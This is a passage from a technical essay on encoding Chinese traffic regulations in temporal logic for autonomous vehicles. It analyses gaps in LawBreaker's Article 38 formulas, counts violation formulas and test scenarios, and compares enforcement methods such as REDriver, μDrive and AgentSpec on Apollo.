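A right turn on red has the same gap. The fourth row leaves out every vehicle turning right, and the fifth applies only if nobody with priority is ahead, so neither row applies to a car that turns right on red into the path of a pedestrian. The article permits the turn only if the car hinders nobody; otherwise the ban on passing a red light applies. The listing exempts all right turns from the ban, including those that the article forbids.

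The quickest repair would be to copy the formula for Article 52, which requires the vehicle, within two time steps, to stand still until no vehicle with priority is ahead:

F[0,2]( speed < 0.5 U ¬priority vehicle ahead )

But an "until" formula is true as soon as its second half is true. A car that passes the other vehicle within two steps no longer has it ahead, so it satisfies the formula without slowing down. Apollo broke none of the Article 52 clauses in LawBreaker's tests, perhaps partly because this formula is so easy to satisfy.

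The article forbids something, so the missing clause should do the same. It also has to remain in force after the vehicle has left the stop line behind, because the pedestrian is on the far side of the junction:

G( turning ∧ passing the line → (¬hindering U out of the junction) )

The clause leaves out the colour of the light, so it covers right turns on red as well as all turns on green. A trace that ends while the car is still in the junction counts as a breach, so the recording has to run until the turn is complete.

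"Hindering" still needs a definition. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, provides a usable model, written for German junctions. It defines a conflict area where the paths of two vehicles cross. The ego vehicle endangers the other if it is in that area less than a second before the other arrives, or enters it less than half a second after the other has left. It also endangers a vehicle within 15 metres behind it if it makes that vehicle brake at 1 metre per second squared or more. The paper leaves out pedestrians, and half a second is a very small margin for someone on foot, so Article 38 would need its own values.

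The red-light row has a further weakness, because it requires a stop and does not forbid crossing the line. Imagine a car that stops half a metre before the line, waits, and then sets off while the light is still red, as some of the complaints to NHTSA allege. While it stands still, it meets the requirement. If it accelerates at 1.5 metres per second squared and the trace has one row per second, it has moved 0.75 metres by the next row. The line is now behind it, and where the junction begins at the line, the guard is false. Maierhofer and colleagues avoid this with a predicate for passing the stop line, which is true when the line is in front of the vehicle now and no longer in front at the next step. With that predicate, the Chinese ban becomes:

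G( red ∧ (¬turning right ∨ someone with priority ahead) → ¬passing the line )

This also covers a car that rolls over the line and stops just beyond it, and it removes the three-step allowance. The vehicle doesn't need that allowance because the article gives no grace period after crossing on red.

### What other formalisms handle well

STL is one of several languages that researchers have used for traffic rules, and the others have different strengths.

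| Formalism | Handles well | Handles less well |
|---|---|---|
| Linear temporal logic | order of events, conditional duties | durations such as "for three seconds" |
| Metric temporal logic | deadlines, durations, references to the past | how narrowly a vehicle complied |
| Signal temporal logic | measured quantities and margins | categories such as colours; mixed units |
| Theorem proving | showing that a predicate is right for all values | complex behaviour, which takes a great deal of work |
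| Logic programs | who has priority over whom | time, which needs an extra argument |
| Defeasible deontic logic | exceptions; "must" as opposed to "may" | customs that nobody has written down |

*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* uses linear temporal logic for German dual carriageways, where many rules concern what a driver may do in a given situation and few set a time limit. Maierhofer and colleagues chose metric temporal logic, which adds time intervals, for motorways and later for junctions. Their version also has operators that refer to the past. At a stop sign, a vehicle that passes the line must have already stood still for at least three seconds within a metre of it. The operator "once" expresses this directly. LawBreaker's operators all refer to the present or the future, so the same rule would have to start from the vehicle's arrival and work forwards.

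A theorem prover is a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. *Formalizing Traffic Rules* describes how Rizaldi and colleagues used one to prove that their predicate for a safe distance was correct. A proof covers every combination of speed and braking, while tests can cover only some. Proof suits a predicate that rests on physics, but it cannot establish that a court would accept the reaction time used in the predicate.

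Logic programs consist of facts and if-then rules from which a program draws conclusions. They suit right of way, where the answer follows from a chain of conditions about signs, directions and who arrived first. In *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, Manas and Paschke cite an earlier formalisation of this kind for junctions without lights. It had to include time as an extra parameter in every statement, so they preferred metric temporal logic. Work on both approaches continues. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) translates traffic rules into Prolog, a language for logic programs, and *MakSafe* (2026) is a framework for safety rules that combines space and time.

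The gaps in LawBreaker's version of Article 38 had little to do with the choice of STL. STL can express a ban on hindering pedestrians once someone has defined a predicate for "hindering". Deontic logic would have made only one of the mistakes harder to make, which was confusing "may" with "must".

### Exceptions

Manas and Paschke give a compact example of an exception. German law requires a vehicle to stop before the line at a red light, but it may cross the line to let an ambulance through. Their basic rule is that if the vehicle is at a junction and the light is red, then the stop line is in front of it and it is stationary. To add the exception, they extend the second half with an "or":

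G( at junction ∧ red → (line in front ∧ stopped) ∨ (priority vehicle behind ∧ crosses the line) )

A car that pulls forward for the ambulance now satisfies the formula, but so does a car that stays where it is and blocks the ambulance, because the first alternative is still true. But Manas and Paschke treat the blocking car as a violation in their tests, since drivers have to give way to emergency vehicles. The formula contains only the permission to cross, so the duty to make way needs its own formula, whose guard is that a priority vehicle is behind the car. LawBreaker contains the reverse error, a permission written as a duty.

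The other common method, which *Formalizing Traffic Rules* uses, puts the negated exception in the guard: if the light is red and no ambulance is behind, then stop. Once an ambulance is behind, this version requires nothing, so the car could drive straight across the junction. The version with "or" at least lists the permitted alternatives, but it covers only crossing the line and doesn't limit what the car does next.

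Both methods require an engineer to edit the original formula for each new exception, and a rule with six exceptions becomes hard to read. In defeasible logic, the general rule and the exception are separate rules, and a separate statement gives the exception priority. When legislators add an exception, the engineer adds a rule without editing the old ones. Researchers have encoded Queensland's overtaking rules in a logic of this kind.

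When two rules conflict and neither is an exception to the other, engineers can rank them. In a lexicographic ranking, the planner first keeps violations of the most important rule as small as possible, and considers the next rule only to choose between plans that are equally good on the first. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) applies this idea to STL specifications. A ranking produces a decision in every conflict, but a fixed order can be too crude, because the planner would delay other traffic for any length of time to avoid even a slight breach of a higher-ranked rule.

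### Checking an encoding

Lawyers can check the plain-language version of a rule, and Maierhofer and colleagues had legal support from a research centre on robotics law in Würzburg. It is harder for lawyers to check that the formula matches the sentence, and the German rule for yellow lights shows what can go wrong. In plain language, a vehicle must not cross on yellow if it can stop before the junction without braking harder than 4 metres per second squared. The formula applies the ban if such braking has been possible *since* the light was last not yellow.

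Under the usual definition of "since", the ban applies only while the car can still brake in time. Stopping from 50 km/h at that rate takes 24 metres. A car half a metre from the line can no longer stop, so the ban lapses just before the car crosses. Read this way, the formula excuses a driver who had 40 metres to stop when the light changed but drove on. The ban should depend on whether the vehicle could have stopped when the light turned yellow. The plain sentence does not specify when stopping must be possible, so a lawyer could approve it without noticing the problem.

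Test traces can reveal such errors if they include the right case. Maierhofer and colleagues wrote scenarios by hand for all their junction rules, because recorded traffic may not contain every situation. *Formalizing Traffic Rules* reports that a run on a public dataset exposed mistakes in its predicates. For the yellow light, the useful trace shows a car that has ample room to stop but keeps going, because a trace of a car that stops properly would satisfy both the faulty formula and the corrected one.

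Other methods cover every case within a limited model. In *Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2024) borrow two that are used to verify computer chips. Their example is a Chinese rule against changing lanes twice in succession, which they interpret as a ban on two changes in the same direction within ten seconds. They encode it both as a formula in metric temporal logic and as a state machine, a diagram of the situations a vehicle can be in and the moves between them. The machine has five states, including "crossing to the left" and "recently moved left". If the vehicle goes from "recently moved left" to "crossing to the left", the machine signals a violation.

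In equivalence checking, a program runs through the possible sequences of moves and checks that the formula and the machine always agree. Over 25 simulated seconds, in one-second steps, the program found 16,666,625 states and no disagreement. Model checking tests the formula against separate properties. For example, a vehicle that moves left, then right, then left again must not count as breaking the rule, because the two moves to the left were not consecutive.

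Wan and colleagues tested whether the method could find a mistake by trying a simpler formula that banned any second move to the left within ten seconds. This formula wrongly classified the left-right-left sequence as an offence. Comparing it with the state machine and checking the property both exposed the error, which a human reviewer could easily miss because the simpler formula looks like a fair reading of the rule.

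Agreement between two encodings has limited value if the same people wrote both from the same misreading of the rule. Wan and colleagues accept that the state machine may be wrong, but argue that a diagram is easier than a formula to compare with the original rule. The ten seconds appear in both versions, so comparing the versions cannot show that ten is the right number. The check also uses the model's time step, so it misses any offence that begins and ends between two steps.

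For Article 38, a model checker given the property "no turning vehicle hinders a pedestrian whom the signal has released" would quickly find the left turn described above. But an engineer who overlooked that duty when writing the formula may also overlook it when choosing properties to check. An easier safeguard is to go through the statute and write, for each thing it forbids, one trace in which a vehicle does it. If the formula stays true on such a trace, it is missing that duty. Two traces, a left turn on green and a right turn on red, each with a pedestrian on the crossing, would have exposed the omission in LawBreaker's listing.

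## Listing the ways a duty can be broken, and why they are few

Checking a drive against Article 38 shows only whether the vehicle satisfied the specification for the whole article. An engineer repairing the software needs more detail. For example, driving on through a yellow light and hesitating at the line break the same clause but need opposite fixes.

Sun and colleagues gave LawBreaker a procedure that lists the logically distinct ways to break a specification, each described by a violation formula. LawBreaker then searches for a matching drive for each formula, so it does not stop at the first and easiest violation.

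### How the procedure works

The procedure splits a specification into simple statements such as "the light is red", then builds the list from them. It finds both the ways to break each part and the ways to satisfy it, because "not" swaps the two.

| Specification | Ways to break it | Ways to satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| simple statement p | ¬p | p |
| φ ∧ ψ | all the ways to break φ, plus all the ways to break ψ | each way to satisfy φ paired with each way to satisfy ψ |
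| φ ∨ ψ | each way to break φ paired with each way to break ψ | all the ways to satisfy φ, plus all the ways to satisfy ψ |
| ¬φ | the ways to satisfy φ | the ways to break φ |
| G φ | F x, for each way x to break φ | G x, for each way x to satisfy φ |
| F φ | G x, for each way x to break φ | F x, for each way x to satisfy φ |

A time interval on G or F carries over unchanged, and "until" has a longer rule of its own.

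The rows for "and" and "or" determine how long the list gets. A vehicle breaks "φ and ψ" by breaking either half, so we add the number of ways to break each. It breaks "φ or ψ" only by breaking both halves, so we multiply them. If there are two ways to break φ and three to break ψ, there are five ways to break "φ and ψ" and six to break "φ or ψ".

Most duties have the form "if guard, then conduct", which means "not the guard, or the conduct". To break such a duty, a vehicle has to meet the guard and fail the conduct. The number of violation formulas is therefore:

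ways to meet the guard × ways to fail the conduct

Suppose a vehicle must have its fog lights and hazard lights on in fog or heavy rain. Either kind of weather meets the guard, and leaving off either set of lights violates the conduct requirement, so there are four violation formulas. If the rule applied only in fog at night, there would be one way to meet the guard and therefore two violation formulas.

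The lists tend to be short, partly because most guards are conditions joined by "and", such as "the light is red, the line is close and the vehicle is not turning right". Each added condition narrows when the duty applies, but there is still only one way to meet them all. The conduct is also often a single comparison, such as a speed below 0.5, which a vehicle can fail in only one way. Many duties therefore have one violation formula, and an "or" in the guard usually adds a second.

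Detailed exceptions can lengthen the list. In simplified form, the British exception for emergency vehicles applies only if the vehicle is on emergency work, waiting would hinder that work, and crossing is unlikely to endanger anyone. Failing any one of these conditions meets the guard, so there are three ways to run the light unlawfully: as an ordinary motorist, as an ambulance driver with no reason to hurry, or as an ambulance driver who puts someone in danger.

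### Nine ways to break Article 38

In LawBreaker's version of Article 38, the red-light rule for vehicles that are not turning right works out as follows.

1. Count the ways to meet the guard. "Red" and "not turning right" have one each, and "stop line or junction within two metres" has two, so there are 1 × 2 × 1 = 2.
2. Count the ways to fail the conduct. The speed has to drop below 0.5 at some point in the next three time steps, so a vehicle fails only by staying at 0.5 or above throughout.
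3. Multiply: 2 × 1 = 2.
4. Replace the "always" in front of the rule with "at some moment", because one lapse is enough to break it.

The first of the two violation formulas is:

F( red ∧ line within 2 m ∧ ¬turning right ∧ G[0,3] speed ≥ 0.5 )

The second has the junction in place of the line. The same steps give the count for the whole article.

| Light and position | Required | Ways to meet the guard | Ways to fail the conduct | Violation formulas |
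|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | move | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Yellow, on the line or in the junction | move | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Yellow, short of the line | stop | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red, not turning right | stop | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Red, turning right, nobody with priority ahead | move | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | | | | 9 |

Six of the nine violation formulas describe a car that fails to move. They come from the three rows in which Sun and colleagues turned a permission into a duty. If the article only allows vehicles to go, those six are not offences, and only three formulas remain.

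The nine also overlap. When a car stands a metre short of the line and the junction begins just beyond it, both halves of "line or junction" are true. If the car then drives through on red, it matches both red-light formulas.

The number of violation formulas also depends on how an engineer words the specification, so it is only a rough measure of the duty itself. If LawBreaker replaced the "or" in each guard with a single variable, such as "at the light" for a line or junction within two metres, the count would fall from nine to five, one for each row, but every drive would get the same verdict.

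Sun and colleagues count 82 violation formulas for the 24 Chinese laws they could test, or about 3.4 per law. Article 38 accounts for three of those laws and nine of the formulas, which is close to the average. The procedure does not check whether a vehicle could ever match a formula. In LawBreaker's tests, no single run of the search matched more than 27 of the 82, but each run used one road layout, such as a T-junction with traffic lights, where many of the laws do not apply.

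### Breaches that the list misses

Sun and colleagues proved that the procedure is sound, meaning that any trace that matches a violation formula breaks the specification. A trace can also break the specification without matching any formula on the list.

The gap comes from the way the procedure handles "eventually". Imagine a rule that a driver whose car breaks down must, within ten seconds, be stationary with the hazard lights on:

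F[0,10]( stationary ∧ hazard lights on )

The procedure lists two ways to break the rule. Either the car is never stationary in those ten seconds, or its hazard lights are never on. Suppose the driver switches the hazard lights on while the car is still rolling and off as it comes to rest. The car was stationary at one moment and had its lights on at another, so neither formula matches, but the driver has still broken the rule because the two never happened together.

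A simple remedy is to add the plain negation of the specification to the end of the list. It matches every breach, but the engineer cannot learn from it which kind occurred.

Any trace that breaks the specification for Article 38 matches at least one of the nine formulas, because the article's guards contain no "eventually" or "until" and each requirement is a single comparison of speed.

The formula for Article 52 tells a vehicle to stand still until nobody with priority is ahead. The procedure lists two ways to breach it: the vehicle keeps moving while another with priority is ahead, or it waits and then sets off too soon. The list misses a third way the formula can be false, because "until" also fails if the awaited moment never comes. If a car waits properly and the recording ends before the other traffic has cleared, the specification is false but neither listed breach matches. The omission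 does no harm here, because the waiting car has obeyed the article.

A duty missing from the specification causes more trouble, since the procedure works only on what the engineer wrote. LawBreaker's version of Article 38 leaves out the ban on hindering others while turning, so none of the nine formulas describes a car that turns into the path of someone with priority. This gap appeared when Wang and colleagues tested μDrive. Apollo entered a junction on green, failed to yield to vehicles going straight on and crashed, but it still passed the three clauses of Article 38, with robustness scores of 14.4, 1.0 and 2.0.

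In another test Apollo turned left at a stop sign without yielding to oncoming traffic, and crashed again. It scored 0.5 on Article 52. Wang and colleagues found both breaches only by inspecting the drives. They explain that LawBreaker's implementation does not support complex right-of-way checks at junctions. Better checks alone would not have detected the breach in the first crash, because the green-light formula requires nothing once a vehicle with priority is ahead.

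### Eight scenarios from six requirements

A violation formula describes a breach in the abstract, while a violation scenario describes a particular situation, including the road layout and other traffic, in which the vehicle commits it. For AgentSpec, Wang and colleagues used eight scenarios and sorted them under six requirements.

| Requirement | Scenarios | What Apollo does |
|---|---|---|
| No collision | 2 | fails to yield on green and crashes; turns left at a stop sign without yielding and crashes |
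| Article 38, traffic lights | 2 | enters the junction on yellow; enters it on red |
| Article 44, lanes | 1 | stops behind an obstacle in the fast lane and does not change lane |
| Article 46, speed in bad weather | 1 | exceeds 30 km/h in fog or rain |
| Article 53, congestion | 1 | approaches a jammed junction and fails to hold back |
| Finish the journey | 1 | gets stuck behind a stationary vehicle |

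Six rules were enough for the eight scenarios, or 1.3 scenarios per rule. Wang and colleagues say this is because each legal requirement yielded only one or two violation scenarios.

Two of the six requirements are not articles of the regulations. Sun and colleagues wrote them for FixDrive:

- No collision: G( ¬ another road user within 0.1 m )
- Finish the journey: G( F[0,200] speed > 0.5 ∨ near the destination )

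A car that gets stuck and never arrives has failed its passengers, but that alone breaks no traffic law. If we set aside the requirements to avoid getting stuck and to arrive, four articles account for five scenarios.

Requirements with more violation formulas do not have more scenarios, so the logic of each duty does not determine the number of scenarios. "No collision" has one violation formula, that another road user comes within 0.1 metres at some moment, and Article 38 has nine, but both have two scenarios.

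The numbers depend partly on how researchers classify a breach. The two crashes that FixDrive lists under "no collision" match the descriptions of the two that Wang and colleagues inspected by hand for μDrive. μDrive put one under Article 38 and the other under Article 52. FixDrive's category is convenient for testing because a program can check for a collision without working out who had priority, but it leaves one breach out of the count for each article.

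| Requirement | AgentSpec | The same eight, with the crashes under their articles | μDrive's test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collision | 2 | – | – |
| Article 38 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Article 44 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Article 46 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Article 52 | – | 1 | 1 |
| Article 53 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Finish the journey | 1 | 1 | – |
| Total | 8 | 8 | 10 |

Counting the crashes under their articles still gives six requirements and eight scenarios, but each requirement now has one to three scenarios instead of one or two. μDrive's test set, from a year earlier, has five scenarios for Article 38 alone.

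In some scenarios, the car also breaks more than one requirement. The car that stops in the fast lane never reaches its destination, so it could equally count under "finish the journey". In LawBreaker's tests, Apollo stayed behind a stationary vehicle at a green light, which Sun and colleagues recorded as a breach of Article 38. In FixDrive, a car stuck behind a stationary vehicle comes under "finish the journey".

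### Counting types and counting cases

Rules appear to be reused far more in AgentSpec's other two domains. Wang and colleagues wrote 25 rules for 750 risky tasks given to a code-writing program, and 12 rules for 250 risky tasks given to a household robot. That is about 30 and 21 cases per rule, compared with 1.3 for driving, but the cases are not the same kind of thing across the three datasets.

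The code-writing tasks come from a test set described in *RedCode* (2024). It began with one seed case for each of 25 kinds of risk, such as deleting sensitive files, and the version that Wang and colleagues used has 30 cases for each. They wrote 25 rules, so the average of 30 cases per rule follows from the size of the dataset.

The eight driving scenarios are more like the 25 kinds of risk than the 750 cases. *TARGET* (Deng, Yao and colleagues, 2023) uses a standard division of scenarios into three levels. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "the car enters the junction on a red light". A logical scenario adds ranges, such as an approach speed of 20 to 60 km/h and a light that turns red when the car is 5 to 50 metres from the line. A concrete scenario fixes every value, such as 43 km/h and 27 metres. Speed and distance vary continuously, so one functional scenario covers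 infinitely many concrete ones.

The people who build a test set choose how many concrete scenarios it contains. *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) contains rules for 34 traffic signs but only 29 types of scenario, because some signs only end a restriction that another sign began, and three signs for side roads have the same legal effect. It puts each type on 100 road layouts taken from real maps and makes ten variants of each layout by changing conditions such as starting speed and traffic density, which gives 29,000 scenarios.

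If Wang and colleagues had expanded their eight driving scenarios in the same way, they would have had 8,000 cases, or more than 1,300 per rule, without changing the rules. The rules might not have worked in all 8,000. If we count types in every domain, the contrast disappears.

| Domain | Rules | Cases | Cases per rule | Types | Types per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code-writing program | 25 | 750 | 30 | 25 kinds of risk | 1.0 |
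| Household robot | 12 | 250 | 21 | 10 kinds of hazard | 0.8 |
| Driving | 6 | 8 | 1.3 | 8 scenarios | 1.3 |

Some types are broader than others, so the last column is only a rough guide. But it gives no reason to think that traffic rules generalise less well than the others.

The household robot does provide one example of real reuse. A single rule against pouring liquid onto anything not meant to get wet prevented 96 of the 250 risky tasks. If no other rule covered those tasks, the remaining 11 rules handled about 14 each. The pouring rule covers so many tasks because its condition concerns the robot's action and the object beneath it, regardless of whether the result would be a ruined laptop or an electric shock.

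### Logic, simulators and selection

The logic of duties explains why a requirement can be broken in only a few ways. If the guard's conditions are all joined by "and" and there is a single required action, there is one violation formula, and even 3.4 formulas per law is a modest number. This logic does not explain why AgentSpec has only one or two scenarios per requirement, since Article 38 alone allows several more.

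Part of the difference comes from what researchers can stage. Wang and colleagues could not use μDrive to prevent violations of six of the 16 laws and clauses in their results, only because the software lacked support. For example, they could send a command to turn on the fog lights, but Apollo's simulated vehicle did not respond. LawBreaker had earlier found Apollo breaking all six. These were real failures in the software, but they could not be used to study enforcement.

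Deng and colleagues ran into the same limit with another simulator. They selected 98 rules from the Texas Driver Handbook and chose to write one scenario description for each. Adding traffic signs and railway tracks more than doubled the number of rules that could run in the simulator, but only to 54 of the 98. Those 54 rules produced 217 concrete scenarios on eight maps, only about four per rule, because many rules needed a sign or road marking that some maps lacked.

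A simulator also has to make the guard true. Smirnova and colleagues note that if cars are placed at random, the conflicting traffic may never appear, so a duty to give way goes untested. They hold back a line of cars on the main road and release it as the tested vehicle approaches. Each type of scenario needs such preparation, which encourages researchers to build a few types and vary them.

Selection had the largest effect. Sun and colleagues took FixDrive's scenarios from μDrive's benchmark because Apollo "consistently violates specifications" in them, and it complied in at most a fifth of the runs in each of the eight. That makes sense for a study of repairs, which needs violations to repair. But a requirement that Apollo always meets contributes no scenario and never appears in the table, so the "one" in "one or two" is a minimum set by how the scenarios were chosen.

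FixDrive's count of two scenarios for Article 38 depends on which scenarios the researchers kept. Judging by the descriptions, FixDrive reuses seven of μDrive's ten scenarios. It leaves out two of the drives through a yellow light and one scenario in which Apollo goes too slowly in the fast lane. It adds one in which the car is stuck behind a stationary vehicle, for a total of eight. Article 38 went from five scenarios to two because two were dropped and one moved to "no collision". Both studies used Apollo 9.0 and LawBreaker's formalisation of the same regulations.

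These numbers depend on the software and method used. In LawBreaker's tests, Apollo 5.0 broke 12 of the 24 laws and Apollo 6.0 broke 14. *VioHawk* (2024) describes a tool that represents traffic law as areas the vehicle must not enter, such as a junction while the light is red, and tries to steer the vehicle into them. Its benchmark contains 42 scenarios in which Apollo breaks traffic law, more than five times as many as AgentSpec's.

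Six rules did suffice for the eight scenarios, but Wang and colleagues' explanation for this is incomplete. Each legal requirement yielded one or two scenarios in this test set largely because of which failures the researchers kept and how they classified them. A fairer test of the logic would try to stage every violation formula and count how many the vehicle matched, which for Article 38 could be anywhere from zero to nine.

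### Planning the work

A rule written for one duty seldom prevents breaches of another. Slowing down in fog, for example, doesn't help a car stuck behind an obstacle. Each new duty is therefore likely to need its own rule, so the work of making a vehicle comply with a whole traffic code grows with the number of duties. AgentSpec's six rules cover four articles and two general requirements. LawBreaker can express 57 provisions of the Chinese regulations, and covering them at one rule each would take nearly ten times as many rules.

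Counting the separate "if, then" statements and grouping them by remedy is a more useful way to estimate that work than counting articles or violation formulas, because one article can contain several duties and many formulas differ only in wording. Article 38 has nine violation formulas in five such statements. These need only two remedies, since the car has to stop in two of the statements and move in the other three. Once an engineer adds the duty not to hinder others, there is a sixth statement, and its remedy is to give way.

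Some reuse occurs that the ratio does not measure. A single red-light rule covers every junction with a light. Rules can also share predicates, as Wang and colleagues note of their code-writing rules against copying and against listing sensitive files. In traffic law, once a library has predicates for whether a stop line is near or a pedestrian has priority, every later rule can use them. The first few duties are therefore likely to take more work than later ones.

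Rules may carry over to other countries too. Smirnova and colleagues took 34 signs from the Russian traffic code and looked for signs with the same meaning in six other countries. The share with an equivalent ranged from 84% in France to 100% in Turkey, with 91% in China. An equivalent sign saves an engineer from starting again, but the engineer still has to check the details, since rules can differ as the Chinese and Dutch rules for a yellow light do.

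## Attaching an action that prevents the breach

A specification can show that a planned drive would break the law, but it doesn't contain the manoeuvre that would prevent the breach. The red-light formula, for example, would become true if the car slowed down, stayed more than two metres from the line or turned right, or if the light changed. The car can't control the light, and turning right would take it off its route. An engineer therefore has to decide which quantities the software may change, and where between the planner and the brakes it may change them.

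| Point of intervention | What changes | Example | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the control module | the brake command | emergency braking | can only stop the car |
| Between planner and control module | points on the planned path | REDriver | relies on the software's predictions |
| The planner's settings | speeds, distances, permitted manoeuvres | μDrive | can use only settings that the planner offers |
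| Inside the planner's calculation | the paths it can choose | limits and penalties | needs access to the planner's code |

Emergency braking requires the least knowledge of the law, but stopping is the wrong response to many breaches. In two of AgentSpec's eight scenarios, the car is already stuck behind an obstacle, and braking would keep it there. If a car stopped in fog because it had exceeded the speed limit for those conditions, the driver behind might see it too late.

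### Repairing the planned path

REDriver works between the planner and the control module and needs no access to the inner workings of either. Sun and colleagues illustrate it with the approach to a red light from the first section. The stop line is 44 metres ahead, and the planned path puts the car 35.85 metres along the road after six seconds and just over the line after eight. The repair has five steps:

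1. Score the plan up to each point in time, and find the first point where the robustness falls below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 10, that point is at six seconds, where the score is 6.15.
2. Calculate the gradient for each variable at that point, meaning how much the score changes per unit of change in the variable. The distance to the stop line and the distance to the junction each have a gradient of 0.5, while the gradient for speed is almost zero.
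3. Choose the variable with the largest gradient among those that the car can control. This rules out the colour of the light.
4. Divide the missing score by the gradient to find the size of the change: (10 − 6.15) / 0.5 = 7.7 metres. If the change would lower the score, halve it and try again.
5. Move the planned position back by that amount, from 35.85 to 28.15 metres, and send the new path to the control module.

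Step 2 needs some extra mathematics because robustness takes the smallest or largest of several values, and those functions are hard to differentiate. Sun and colleagues replace them with smooth approximations. For the largest of x₁ to xₘ, they use

ln(e^(a·x₁) + … + e^(a·xₘ)) / a, with a = 10.

The repair raises the score to 13.85, well above the target of 10, because the calculation treated the two distances as separate variables. In this example, the junction begins at the stop line, so moving the car back increases both.

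The new path is also physically inconsistent. The next point stays where it was, three-quarters of a metre past the line on red. To get there from the repaired position, the car would have to cover 16.6 metres in two seconds. That is an average of about 30 km/h, faster than it goes anywhere in the original plan. Sun and colleagues leave out the links between variables because including them would amount to rebuilding the planner. They can leave them out because the planner keeps producing new paths, about ten times a second in Apollo, and REDriver checks each one. No single repair has to get the car safely to the end of the path, as long as the repairs together slow it in time.

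A second check covers commands that are not part of the path. If the law requires fog lights and the control module has left them off, REDriver changes the command.

In the experiments, Sun and colleagues used much lower thresholds, from 0 to 1.2, and ran Apollo 7.0 through each of three junctions 100 times per threshold. The table shows how many runs satisfied the specification for Article 38.

| Junction | Apollo alone | REDriver, threshold 0 | REDriver, best threshold | REDriver, threshold 1.0 |
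|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined | 40 | 73 | 99 | 80 |
| Single-direction | 18 | 26 | 96 | 35 |
| T-junction | 45 | 41 | 55 | 43 |

A threshold of 0 can leave too little time to react, while a threshold of 1.0 makes REDriver intervene far too often. At the single-direction junction, it changed 3.6% of the paths with a threshold of 0.9 and 42.6% with a threshold of 1.0. Sun and colleagues explain that many lawful paths score exactly 1. The numbers used to code the light's colours may be responsible, since a car that crosses on green has a lowest score of 1 under the red-light formula. If so, the best threshold depends partly on how the colours were numbered.

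At the first two junctions, Apollo failed because it hesitated at a green light. REDriver made it go, which cut the average journey at the double-lined junction from 71 seconds to about 45. But Article 38 permits drivers to go on green and does not require it, so these large gains are in traffic flow more than in compliance. At the T-junction, Apollo sometimes issued its own stop command because of heavy traffic. That command overrides the repaired path, which is sensible but limited what REDriver could achieve.

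### Changing the planner's settings

A planner has many settings, such as its cruising speed and the distance it keeps from the vehicle ahead. μDrive changes these settings through enforcement rules, and the planner then works out a path as usual. A rule has a name, a trigger, any number of conditions, one or more actions and, optionally, an event that ends it. When the trigger occurs and all the conditions are true, the new settings apply until the ending event, if the rule has one.

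Article 46 of the Chinese regulations sets a limit of 30 km/h in fog or rain. μDrive joins conditions with "and", so the two kinds of weather need separate rules. The rule for rain could look like this:

```
rule "At most 30 km/h in rain"
trigger
  always
condition
  is_raining
then
  max_speed(30)
until
  rain_stopped
end
```

The rule for fog is the same but uses `is_foggy` and `fog_stopped`. μDrive also offers `rain_started` as a trigger, but a rule that used it might never start if the rain began before the journey. With `always`, the program checks the condition throughout the drive. If it is both foggy and rainy, both rules apply, and the limit remains in force until both rules have ended.

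The article imposes the limit only when visibility is below 50 metres, but these rules omit that condition, so a car following them would drive very slowly through light drizzle on a fast road. Wang and colleagues don't include visibility among their example conditions, so an engineer would have to add it. The article also covers snow, dust storms and hail, each of which would need its own rule.

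The rules don't specify how hard to brake either. A car travelling at 80 km/h when the fog starts needs about seven seconds and 106 metres to slow to 30 km/h at 2 metres per second squared. Another μDrive action, `decrease_to`, lets the author set the deceleration and the final speed.

In AgentSpec the rain rule is shorter:

```
rule @slow_in_rain
trigger
  state_change
check
  is_raining
enforce
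  max_speed(30)
end
```

In AgentSpec, `end` only closes the text of the rule, whereas a μDrive rule can name the event that ends its effect. An engineer who wants the speed limit to lapse after the rain has to arrange that separately, for example with a second rule that restores the old setting. AgentSpec's general actions include asking the user for approval and having a language model reconsider its plan, which are not much use when a car is two seconds from a junction. For driving, Wang and colleagues reused μDrive's conditions and actions.

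Most μDrive actions take effect in about a tenth of a second, at the planner's next cycle. A lane-change action takes about a second because it requires a new route. Some settings correspond closely to differences between countries' traffic laws. For example, one controls whether the car may turn right on red, so an engineer could switch it on for China and off for Britain.

Wang and colleagues designed μDrive to express riders' preferences, and its rules can make a car either more or less compliant with traffic law. One action sets whether the car obeys traffic signs. An example rule raises the maximum speed by 10 km/h on motorways in Madeira in good weather, and the source given for this legal exception is a Reddit post. The language doesn't check whether a rule is lawful, so whoever writes the rule still needs a specification and a reliable source for it.

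Some of μDrive's success also depended on input from outside the planner. Apollo doesn't detect the weather, so Wang and colleagues added an interface to supply that information. For jammed junctions and turns where Apollo had to yield, they used commands that a rider can give during the drive, such as "stop" and "launch". These tests show that Apollo can carry out the right action, but not that it can recognise when the action is needed.

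### Comparing the methods on eight scenarios

For FixDrive, Sun and colleagues compared Apollo alone, Apollo with REDriver, and Apollo with μDrive rules written by a language model. They ran each scenario 20 times and recorded the percentage of runs that met the requirement.

| | What Apollo does wrong | Apollo | REDriver | Selected FixDrive repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | turns on green without yielding and crashes | 0 | 0 | 100 |
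| S2 | turns left at a stop sign without yielding and crashes | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| S3 | enters the junction on yellow | 20 | 60 | 100 |
| S4 | enters the junction on red | 0 | 85 | 100 |
| S5 | stops behind an obstacle in the fast lane | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| S6 | exceeds 30 km/h in fog or rain | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| S7 | approaches a jammed junction | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| S8 | gets stuck behind a stationary vehicle | 0 | 0 | 100 |

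REDriver did best in S5 and S6. In S6 the breach is driving too fast, and REDriver can reduce speed directly.

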